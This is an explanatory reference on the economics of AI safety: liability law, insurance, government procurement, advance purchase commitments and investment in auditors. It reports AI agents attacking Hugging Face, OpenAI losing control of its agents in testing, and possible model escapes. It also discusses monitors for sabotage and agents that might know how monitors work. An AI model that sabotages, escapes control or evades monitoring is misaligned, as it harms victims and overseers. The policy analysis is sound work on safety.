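Japan's law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, strictly liable with no cap and required it to carry insurance. In 2008 Tepco's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but the company put off stronger protection. After the 2011 disaster its liabilities far exceeded what it could pay, and the government took control of it in 2012.

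| Rule | Yearly value of the safeguard to the developer | Would it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $25 million | No |
| Weil's punitive damages in full | $500 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $70 million | No |
| Shared liability, developer acts alone | $25 million | No |
| Shared liability, all ten adopt the safeguard | $250 million | Yes |
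| Insurance of $200 billion | $125 million | Yes |
| Insurance of $500 million | About $25 million | No |
| Price-Anderson amounts, with the cap | About $0.3 million | No |

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for building AI policy around liability because it directly addresses the harm that developers impose on others. He is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The example supports their view for catastrophic risk, at least for now. The versions of liability that work need new laws, a change in constitutional doctrine or far more insurance than anyone sells, so they may take longer than an audit mandate.

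### Europe makes software makers liable

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software and AI systems sold after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability for a weakness in its software.

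The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that it now also includes medically recognised psychological harm and removes the old limits on liability. But only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive also does not cover money that an agent loses for its user.

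The directive may also not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test, because it applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service. Some of the most serious risks arise before release. Some member states could also miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for passing the necessary legislation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that only Hungary had done so.

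In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people and businesses to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents.

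Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software as a product, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### The American lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, accusing the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

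California is asking the San Francisco court to impose financial penalties on OpenAI and order changes to its practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The changes could matter more to safety companies than the penalties, because a court can order a developer to take precautions that no statute requires.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the attorney general wants Altman to be held personally liable. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that in late September the state asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new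 models without safety measures approved by an outside group. If the court agreed, the need for outside approval would put much more pressure on OpenAI than Illinois's $1 million fine.

Most of the other prominent cases concern harm to individual users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after his death. OpenAI now faces about a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios. These suits give developers reason to pay for age checks and protection for people in crisis, but much less reason to pay for tests for biological weapons or sabotage risks.

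Under California's AB 316, a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes.

Support for liability now crosses party lines. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, have endorsed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticised AI companies for seeking a liability shield (The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026)). A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But courts have decided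 little so far, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told The Indian Express that "we haven't seen the firm-busting case yet".

### What an audit is worth in court

Under California's SB 813, the voluntary scheme for approving auditors, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case when someone sues a developer. A court can treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, but the developer can still lose.

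Even a small advantage could pay for an audit. Suppose a developer faces $200 million of claims a year and has a 50% chance of losing each one. If a good audit lowered that chance to 45%, the developer would save $10 million a year on average, twice the $5 million assumed earlier for an audit. Nobody knows whether the real effect will be that large.

An audit can also help victims who sue the developer. If the auditor warned of a flaw and the developer ignored it, the victims would have good evidence of negligence. This gives the developer a reason to fix what the auditor finds, but also another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

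A law could make audits far more valuable to developers by barring lawsuits against any developer that passes one. In the example, a $5 million audit would then save the developer $100 million. But after passing, the developer would have little further reason to prevent harm, and victims would bear the cost of the auditor's mistakes. California's weaker rule creates less demand for audits but avoids most of this danger.

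### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered harm from AI without mentioning it, but insurers are now writing exclusions. In January 2026, the company that drafts standard policy wording for most American insurers issued forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that one form excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another, according to aicentral, leaves physical harm covered.

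AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own, so a regulatory filing doesn't prove that customers have lost cover. By November, though, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

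*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers what might happen if a company's AI agent attacked another business.

| Policy | What it might cover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's cyber policy | Repairs, data recovery and lost business | Few, as AI exclusions are still uncommon here |
| Agent operator's cyber policy | Claims by the victim | The attack must count as a "system failure" |
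| Operator's professional policy | Claims that it failed to take reasonable steps | The victim must show that the operator did something wrong |
| Operator's general liability policy | Claims by strangers | Broad AI exclusions |
| Directors' and officers' policy | Claims against the company's leaders | Exclusions for AI or deliberate acts |

The business that suffers the attack is therefore more likely to have cover than the one whose agent caused it.

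Some insurers sell coverage specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re insures both companies that build models and companies that use them. Armilla, a specialist, tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to insure it, and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. These products mostly cover everyday errors, such as an AI agent ordering too much stock.

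### Can an insurer do the job of a regulator?

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to prevent it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, wants to build a business on this incentive by setting standards for AI products, certifying those that meet them and providing insurance in case something still goes wrong. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) compares the certificate to SOC 2, a security report that business customers often request from software suppliers.

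AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 from backers including Ralston, the safety investor. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, often cites the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin helped found in 1752, which encouraged safer building in Philadelphia. Some startup founders welcomed the idea, while others saw a "new racket" they would have to pay for.

Insurance could partly solve the problem of lenient auditors, because an insurer that approves a dangerous product may have to pay the claim, while an auditor that does still gets its fee. But the insurer will only care about losses up to the policy limit. With a limit of $500 million, the safeguard in the earlier example saves the insurer $250,000 a year, so it won't spend millions checking whether a developer has it.

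Insurance can also reduce the demand for safety. The bank described earlier would pay $300,000 for a monitor because it cuts expected losses by $600,000. If an insurer agreed to cover 90% of those losses for a fixed premium, the monitor would save the bank only $60,000, and the bank wouldn't buy it. The bank would buy it if the insurer lowered the premium by $540,000 for customers with the monitor, or refused to cover anyone without it. An AI exclusion would also give the bank a reason to buy the monitor, since the bank would again bear the whole loss, but anyone the bank harmed would be less likely to receive compensation.

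### Does insurance prevent losses or only spread them?

American anaesthetists provide one of the best examples of prevention. In the 1980s, researchers studied insurers' malpractice claim files and found many cases in which better monitoring of the patient's breathing could have prevented death or brain damage. The profession adopted monitoring standards, some insurers lowered their premiums, and anaesthesia became much safer. Better equipment also contributed, so insurance explains only part of the improvement.

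Evidence from car insurance suggests that insurance can reduce safety. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states that made car insurance compulsory and found in 2004 that wider coverage led to more road deaths, probably because insured drivers took less care.

The record of cyber insurance is mixed. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as two-step logins. Claims on standalone American cyber policies then fell from about 70% of premiums in 2020 to around 45% in 2022. But insurers had also raised prices steeply, which lowers the percentage even if no customer becomes safer.

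Insurers may not be able to reuse those requirements for AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's new company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains if they believe their current methods don't work.

The anaesthetists had many similar claims to learn from, and an insurer of AI assistants soon will too, but an insurer of catastrophes has none. It also can't rely on its customers' losses being independent. Suppose it sells $5 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. It expects to pay $50 million a year, and if the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $100 million in a given year is less than 1 in 500. If the businesses all use the same model and would all fail together, it has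 a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion. This is why Kalinich is more worried about a fault in a widely used model than about a large loss at one company.

A mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers could take on some of this risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC, so he has a commercial interest in insurance as a form of regulation. Nuclear power provides a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators set up a joint inspection body, and a mutual insurer considered its ratings when setting premiums. But the government also licensed and inspected every reactor, and could shut one down.

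Ordinary AI insurance may bring safety companies more revenue than frontier audits. Newsmax cites a Deloitte estimate that global AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. Assuming they spend 5% of that on testing and monitoring, insurers would pay up to $240 million a year for this work, almost five times the middle estimate for yearly frontier audits. Most of this spending would address mistakes by chatbots and business agents, because insurers expect to pay claims for those mistakes.

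## Can governments and donors create demand by buying?

Governments can bring safety companies customers without passing an audit law. They can refuse to buy AI from suppliers that haven't passed a test, which gives those suppliers a reason to pay for one. The US government has long set security conditions for the cloud computing it buys. Governments and donors can also buy safety work themselves, or promise to buy a product that nobody has made yet. A group of companies has made a similar promise to buy carbon removal.

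### How FedRAMP made cloud companies pay for assessments

FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) is the security approval that US agencies are supposed to require before they use a cloud service. In the traditional process, the supplier documents its security controls, hires an accredited outside assessor to test them, fixes the problems the assessor finds and submits the results. After approval, the supplier must keep monitoring its systems. Other agencies can reuse the security documents instead of starting again.

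In 2016 FedRAMP's director calculated what four similar suppliers had spent on authorization. Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) reports average costs of $1.1 million for engineering, $400,000 for documentation, $500,000 for outside assessment and $250,000 for reviews and updates. Monitoring cost another $1 million a year. Outside assessors therefore received 22% of the initial cost, less than half the amount spent on engineering.

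In the purchase condition, the federal contract adds to *b*. At those averages, a supplier would spend $7.25 million on approval over five years. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales before approval costs, it needs about $36 million in federal sales over that time to break even, which is easy for Amazon or Microsoft but hard for a startup.

The condition did create business. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that approvals at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. They had risen about another 60% by April 2023. *Securealities*, a 2019 report by the security firm Coalfire, describes the company as the largest provider of FedRAMP services to cloud suppliers. These figures show that suppliers bought assessments, but they don't measure how many attacks the assessments prevented.

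Agencies also broke the rule, which gives suppliers less reason to pay for approval. In the earlier review, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 unapproved services. At the time of a later review, nine agencies were still using unapproved services, and GAO noted that the White House budget office had not set up adequate monitoring.

Approval was also slow. *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that the central review board handled about three suppliers a quarter because it lacked resources. At that rate, about twelve reviews a year, it would barely keep up with ten frontier developers even if each released only one model a year. The government has since replaced the board.

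### What federal AI contracts require

Federal AI contracts now carry conditions too, but they mostly concern accuracy, political neutrality and data protection. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes how the Pentagon is applying them. A contractor gets 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model may have broken the principles. Officials can ask for information about a model's evaluations and safeguards, but they do so to check that it is truthful and neutral.

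The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has its own clause for language models that handle government data, in effect since 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must generally keep that data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-approved services, report security incidents within 72 hours, and let officials oversee the system and intervene. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors, and can suspend its use at any time.

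The supplier doesn't have to hire an outside tester. It must check that its subcontractors can handle government data, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that it can use existing audit or certification documents. This requirement may create some work for ordinary security assessors.

None of these conditions requires testing models for sabotage, loss of control or help with biological weapons. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished.

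A government can also use its buying power against safety measures. An earlier draft of the GSA clause would have let agencies use a model for "any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's own safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, as Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* reports. Suppliers that expect this treatment have a reason to make fewer safety commitments.

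A safety condition on federal contracts could lead a developer to buy an audit, even if the government has little leverage. CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI* reports that federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that its leverage is indeed small. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue, earns 0.5% of it from federal contracts and keeps a fifth of that as profit. It would lose $20 million a year by giving up the contracts, four times the $5 million assumed earlier for an audit, so it would buy the audit to keep them, but it would not delay a major release by three months.

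### California and Britain

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, gave two California departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to attest to their policies and safeguards. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order covers suppliers anywhere in the country, does not require agencies to review existing contracts, and lacks the force of law.

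A company can attest to its own policies without paying an outsider. The order also mostly concerns subjects other than AI safety, since the Governor of California later summarised it as protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. California could use the order to create demand for safety work by asking suppliers of frontier models for a report from one of the state's approved auditors.

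Britain has so far relied more on technology-push. A government roadmap of September 2025 promised £11 million for new ways of checking AI systems and a path towards professional certification for the people who check them. It did not require departments to buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside check.

### Government contracts for safety work

When a government buys safety work directly, it can order tests for the risks that worry it most. The taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute brought in outside groups in 2023, including Faculty, Apollo Research and the security company Trail of Bits. The European AI Office offered about €9 million in 2025 for help assessing severe risks, and METR has a contract to advise the office on loss of control.

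The sums are modest. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its American counterpart's at $10 million. If the British institute spent a quarter of its budget on outside testers, they would earn $20 million, or 40% of the middle estimate for the Illinois-style audit market. The quarter is a guess, and the institute's own staff do much of its work.

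The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, but it does work with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a data and testing company, tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the possible harm. The findings bear directly on chemical weapons, but Scale didn't sell the work to the government. The two worked under a joint research agreement, to which US law lets the government contribute staff and equipment but not money.

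OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That would probably improve testing, but it might not help safety companies unless the government hires private testers to do the work. A developer that gets a respected government test free has less reason to pay for a private one.

### Frontier's promise to buy carbon removal

The best-known advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it exists, was for vaccines. According to Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, pneumococcal disease killed hundreds of thousands of people a year in the 2000s, mostly in countries that couldn't pay for new treatments, so companies invested little. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a suitable vaccine.

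Frontier, the carbon removal fund led by Stripe, borrowed the idea. It works as follows:

1. Companies pledge money. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started the fund in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026 a partly different group, which includes Google, H&M and Anthropic, added $915 million.
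2. Frontier's staff vet suppliers. They had examined more than 500 by June 2026.
3. A supplier with an early technology can get a research grant or a small purchase, typically worth $250,000 to $1.5 million. Frontier pays for these purchases before the supplier removes any carbon.
4. A more mature supplier can get an offtake agreement, usually for $10 million to $50 million. Bebbington (2024), in *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template*, describes this as a contract for a set number of tonnes at a set price over a set number of years.
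5. The buyers pay under the offtake agreement only when the supplier delivers.

In August 2025, for instance, Frontier (2025) announced that its buyers would pay Planetary $31.3 million to remove 115,211 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $272 a tonne. Planetary removes carbon dioxide by adding alkaline minerals to seawater. It can show the contract to a bank or an investor, but it earns nothing from the contract if the method fails.

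Frontier's *Progress* (2026) gives the position in October 2026.

| | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $1.8 billion | |
| Contracted | $679 million | 38% of the pledge |
| Tonnes contracted | 1,835,427 | |
| Tonnes delivered | 91,837 | 5% of the tonnes contracted |

About 70% of the deliveries came in the year before that, so deliveries are growing fast from a low base. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) also says that the number of companies in the field has risen from about a dozen to hundreds since 2022. Frontier can't take credit for all of that growth, because the US tax credit and a much larger private buyer were supporting the same companies.

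Microsoft made up about 90% of the carbon removal market in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. It has contracted for 36.4 million tonnes, twenty times as much as Frontier, according to S&P Global. In April 2026 its staff told some suppliers that it was pausing purchases, citing financial reasons in one case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). ESG Today reports that Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

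The Carbon Business Council, a trade group, saw no fundamental threat to the industry's growth. Suppliers with signed contracts still have a customer, and *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) finds that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier account for 90% of the tonnes delivered so far. But those buyers account for only 17% of the tonnes contracted. A supplier hoping to finance a large new plant may have lost the only customer big enough to support it.

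Frontier intends its commitment to keep suppliers in business until policy creates demand, because it does not expect voluntary buyers to support the industry indefinitely. It now wants every deal to lead towards lasting demand from carbon markets, industrial regulation or government purchasing, and it favours places that have passed such policies or probably will.

### Could a fund promise to buy a sabotage monitor?

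A similar promise for AI safety does not seem to exist yet. One of the closest proposals, from Hadfield and Clark, would guarantee customers for red-teaming by law rather than by promising to buy it. Another is the British government's offer in November 2025 to be the first customer for up to £100 million of AI chips from British startups, but that offer is unrelated to safety.

The contract would have to define a product, and a promise to pay for "an aligned model" would lead to a legal dispute over whether a model qualified. A monitor for AI agents is a better candidate, because testers can plant acts of sabotage among ordinary work and count how many it catches. A fund could promise to buy any monitor that catches at least 80% of planted sabotage while raising a false alarm on no more than one ordinary action in 1,000. Without the second condition, a monitor could pass by flagging everything.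 These terms are close to the cautious setting that the software company in the earlier example didn't want to pay for, so the fund would be buying something that private customers undervalue.

The test has to be hard to pass by luck. If testers plant 50 acts of sabotage, a monitor with a true detection rate of only 70% has about an 8% chance of catching the 40 it needs to pass. A supplier that submitted ten slightly different versions, each facing a fresh test, would have a 56% chance that at least one passed. With 200 planted acts and the same 80% pass mark, the chance for a single version falls to about one in 1,000. The fund should also limit how often a supplier can try.

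The tests must also be kept secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a good test must use data that no model has seen. The testers would need to invent new kinds of sabotage for each round, and some of them should know how the monitor works, since a capable agent inside a developer might know too. Even then, a monitor might miss a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to plant.

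Suppliers need a fixed target before they invest, but AI agents will be much more capable by 2030, and a monitor that passes a test designed for today's agents may be useless by the time it is ready. Carbon removal mostly avoids this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide will be the same in 2030. The fund could fix the catch rate and let an independent panel update the attacks used in the test. Suppliers would then depend on the panel's fairness as well as their own skill, and would want a higher price.

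A monitor is also useful only if developers run it. The vaccine fund subsidised doses that countries had asked for, which kept it from paying for unused vaccines. The safety fund could likewise pay for each year that a frontier developer runs the monitor at the tested setting. But developers may not want outside software monitoring their most secret projects, so several would have to agree to take part before the fund made its promise.

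The price must at least cover the supplier's costs, including the risk of failure:

*p* ≥ *c* + *R* / (*h* × *n*)

where *p* is the payment for one developer for one year, *c* is the yearly cost of running the monitor there, *R* is the cost of the research, *h* is the chance that the research succeeds, and *n* is the number of developer-years the supplier expects to sell. Suppose the research costs $10 million and has a 25% chance of success, running the monitor costs $1 million a year, and the supplier expects to serve four developers for five years. The price must be at least $3 million, and the fund needs $60 million. If the chance of success is only 10%, the price doubles to $6 million. Nobody knows the true chance, so the fund could easily offer too little and attract no one, or pay far more than necessary.

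Critics of the vaccine commitment made the second complaint. Donald Light, a health-policy scholar, argued that much of the money rewarded GSK and Pfizer for vaccines they had already developed for rich countries. Supporters replied that the companies still had to build factories to supply poor countries. A safety fund could make the same mistake by setting a target that a commercial monitor already meets.

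Suppliers must also believe that the fund will pay years from now. Frontier developers have the money to support the fund but would benefit from an easy test. A government agency depends on future budgets, and CAISSI's annual budget would pay for only three developer-years. A foundation could put the $60 million in a separate account and let the panel decide when to release it, which would protect suppliers if the foundation later changed its mind, as Microsoft reportedly did.

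### Purchase commitments and grants of the same size

In this example, the commitment costs the fund nothing if the research fails and $60 million if it succeeds, or $15 million on average. The fund could instead give the team a $10 million grant and spend another $20 million running the monitor if it works, which also costs $15 million on average. But if the research fails, as it does in three cases out of four, the supplier and its investors lose $10 million under the commitment, while the fund loses it under the grant.

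Investors would want to do better than break even on such a risky project. If they wanted the expected profit from sales to be twice the cost of the research, the price would rise to $5 million and the full commitment to $100 million. The fund would be paying them to take the risk, which makes little sense for a large foundation that can afford to fund a few failed projects.

A fund with the same $60 million could give grants to four teams and keep $20 million to run a successful monitor. If the teams' chances were independent, at least one would succeed 68% of the time. They probably wouldn't be fully independent, since all four might fail for the same scientific reason. A fund using the commitment would struggle to attract four teams at $3 million, because each would expect only part of the sales.

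| | Grant | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| When the payer spends the money | Before or during the research | After the product passes the test |
| Who loses if the research fails | The payer | The supplier and its investors |
| What the payer must know in advance | Which teams are likely to do good work | What to buy, how to test it and what to pay |
| Likely waste | Research that nobody uses | A product that passes the test but doesn't work, or one that suppliers would have made anyway |

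The main advantage of a commitment is that the payer doesn't have to pick the team. Even a supplier no grant-maker has heard of can borrow against the promise if it knows it has a good idea. This helps most when the goal is clear and many methods might reach it, so it helps little with interpretability, where researchers can't yet agree on what a finished product would do.

Frontier uses both tools, depending on how mature the technology is. Even the test for a sabotage monitor is still at the early stage. Someone would first have to pay researchers to build the test and show that monitors with higher scores catch more sabotage. A grant is the natural way to fund that work because the test has no obvious buyer.

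## How should an investor or donor act before the demand exists?

Most investors and donors can't promise $60 million for a product that nobody has made, but they can buy shares in a safety company now or pay people who are trying to change the law. The shares are largely a bet on legislation, because the company's best customers may not buy until a law requires it.

### A stake in an auditing company

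Suppose, as an illustration, that an investor pays $2 million for 10% of a young auditing company. If a broad audit mandate arrives within the life of the investor's fund, the company will be worth $300 million. If it doesn't, the company will be worth $10 million. The expected value of the stake is

*E* = 10% × (*q* × $300 million + (1 − *q*) × $10 million)

where *q* is the chance of a mandate. At 20%, the stake is worth $6.8 million, more than three times its price. At 5% it is worth $2.45 million, a poor reward for money that the investor may not see again for ten years.

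The Illinois audits are already law, so an investor would be betting on broader rules, such as California's November proposals. Even if a buyer paid ten times revenue, a company would need $30 million in yearly sales to sell for $300 million. That is 60% of the middle estimate of yearly spending on frontier audits.

An investor who pays $2 million for a tenth of the company values it at $20 million, which is a fair price only if the chance of a mandate is about 3%. If everyone thought the chance was 20%, the company would cost $68 million and $2 million would buy less than 3% of it. As with the failed climate bill, an investor profits by judging the law's chances better than other investors do.

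Three common problems reduce the value of the stake.

| Change to the example | Value at a 20% chance | Value at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.8 million | $2.45 million |
| Dilution: the company sells a fifth of itself in each of three later rounds | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Delay: the exit takes five years, and the investor wants 15% a year | $3.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Repeal: a 30% chance that legislators cancel the mandate before the exit | $5.1 million | $2.0 million |
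| All three | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |

Dilution leaves the investor with about 5% of the company instead of 10%. Without a mandate, the result could be worse than the table suggests, because later investors usually have the right to get their money back first, so a $10 million sale might leave nothing for anyone else.

If the exit takes ten years instead of five, the original $6.8 million is worth only $1.7 million today. The company also has to sell more shares to pay its staff while it waits. At the online meeting that Mozilla Ventures describes, Astrid Scholz suggested more revenue-based finance, in which investors take a share of sales instead of waiting for an exit. That suits a company with customers, but a company waiting for a mandate has little revenue to share.

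The 30% chance of repeal is a guess, though the 2025 cuts to American climate support show that the risk is real. Taking all three problems into account, the stake is worth $2 million only if the chance of a mandate is above about one in three.

The investor can often gain more from a company that has other customers than from a better chance of a mandate. If the company also sold monitors to banks and would be worth $60 million without a mandate, the stake would be worth $7.2 million at a 5% chance of a mandate, before accounting for any of these problems. That is more than the stake in the original company would be worth at a 20% chance. But selling to banks would shift the company's work towards their problems, so the safer investment may do less about catastrophic risk.

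### How likely is a mandate?

California's recent bills give a rough idea of how often such requirements become law. A California Assembly analysis from July 2026 describes six proposals since 2025 that included independent AI audits, counting a pair of twin chatbot bills as one. Legislators amended four of them to remove the requirement, and another was still waiting for a vote. The sixth became law in September. One success in six is close to the 20% in the example, but six bills from one legislature are a very small sample.

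The successful bill also shows how an investor can correctly predict regulation and still lose money. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* explains that the bill makes companies that run companion chatbots pay for independent child-safety audits. An auditor that specialises in biological weapons or sabotage would gain few customers from this requirement.

### Paying to change the odds

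Now suppose a $2 million grant for policy work raises the chance of the broad mandate by one percentage point. The company's expected value rises by 1% of the $290 million difference between the two outcomes, or $2.9 million. The investor owns a tenth of the company and gains only $0.29 million, so the grant would have to raise the chance by about seven points to pay for itself.

The company's owners would together gain $0.9 million after paying for the grant, so they have reason to share the cost, although each would prefer the others to pay. Rival auditors would benefit without paying anything. An investor network can help by collecting money from many of those who stand to gain.

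A donor may still prefer the grant because they can count the harm that the audits prevent. The audit at the start of this reference cost $20 million a year and prevented $100 million of expected loss. If a mandate made ten developers buy one, society would gain $800 million a year after costs, and one percentage point of that is $8 million a year. In the first year, society would gain four times what the grant cost, even if the donor got no money back.

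This calculation has two weak points. First, an audit that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by less than one in 50,000 costs more than it saves, so a grant that brings such audits closer does harm. Second, nobody can observe a change of one percentage point in the odds. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, met congressional staff more than 400 times in two years, and it is hard to say how far it moved the odds. It closed in 2025 for lack of money. Clumsy lobbying can also turn a safety law into a partisan issue, and American private foundations pay a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying.

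The safety benefit of buying shares is uncertain too. If another investor would have bought the same shares, the donor has changed who owns the company without adding any safety work. The donor's money matters most in companies that ordinary investors won't fund, but those investments are also the most likely to lose money.

One advantage of shares over grants is that a donor can give away the profits. In 2024 Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation took a small stake in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha reports that they invested $5 million and that the stake's value has risen about 30-fold, although another of its articles gives the original sum as $7.5 million. On the lower figure, the stake is worth roughly $150 million, enough for 75 grants like the one in the example. But this gain came from a frontier developer, whose success didn't depend on a safety mandate.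 While the foundations hold the shares, they also have a financial interest in a company that the rules they support would regulate.

### Suppliers, rules or non-profits first?

Ralston wants investors to back safety companies now, arguing that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". His Safe AI Fund has invested in Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computations take place, in the insurance startup AIUC, and in Chimera, which protects small businesses from cyberattacks. Mawby and Landes also favour founding companies early, partly so that governments have something to mandate.

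Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in AI assurance. Its second fund received $2.5 million from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, a company that verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and a lab that builds private AI for organisations with sensitive data. Of the three, only Apollo works mainly on the risk of losing control of AI.

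Investing early makes practical sense because a law can't work without people to carry it out. A company that started in 2024 will be better prepared for the Illinois audits than one that starts in 2027. Industry groups have also argued against requiring audits because there are too few auditors, and early investment weakens that objection.

But the funds are small, and most of their money goes elsewhere. Mozilla Ventures started with $35 million and has made about 55 investments. Ex/ante, which backs privacy and security tools, raised $33 million. Their combined $68 million is slightly less than the $71 million METR raised from donors in six months. ImpactAlpha suggests that investors' worries about extinction are giving way to more ordinary concerns about governance and compliance.

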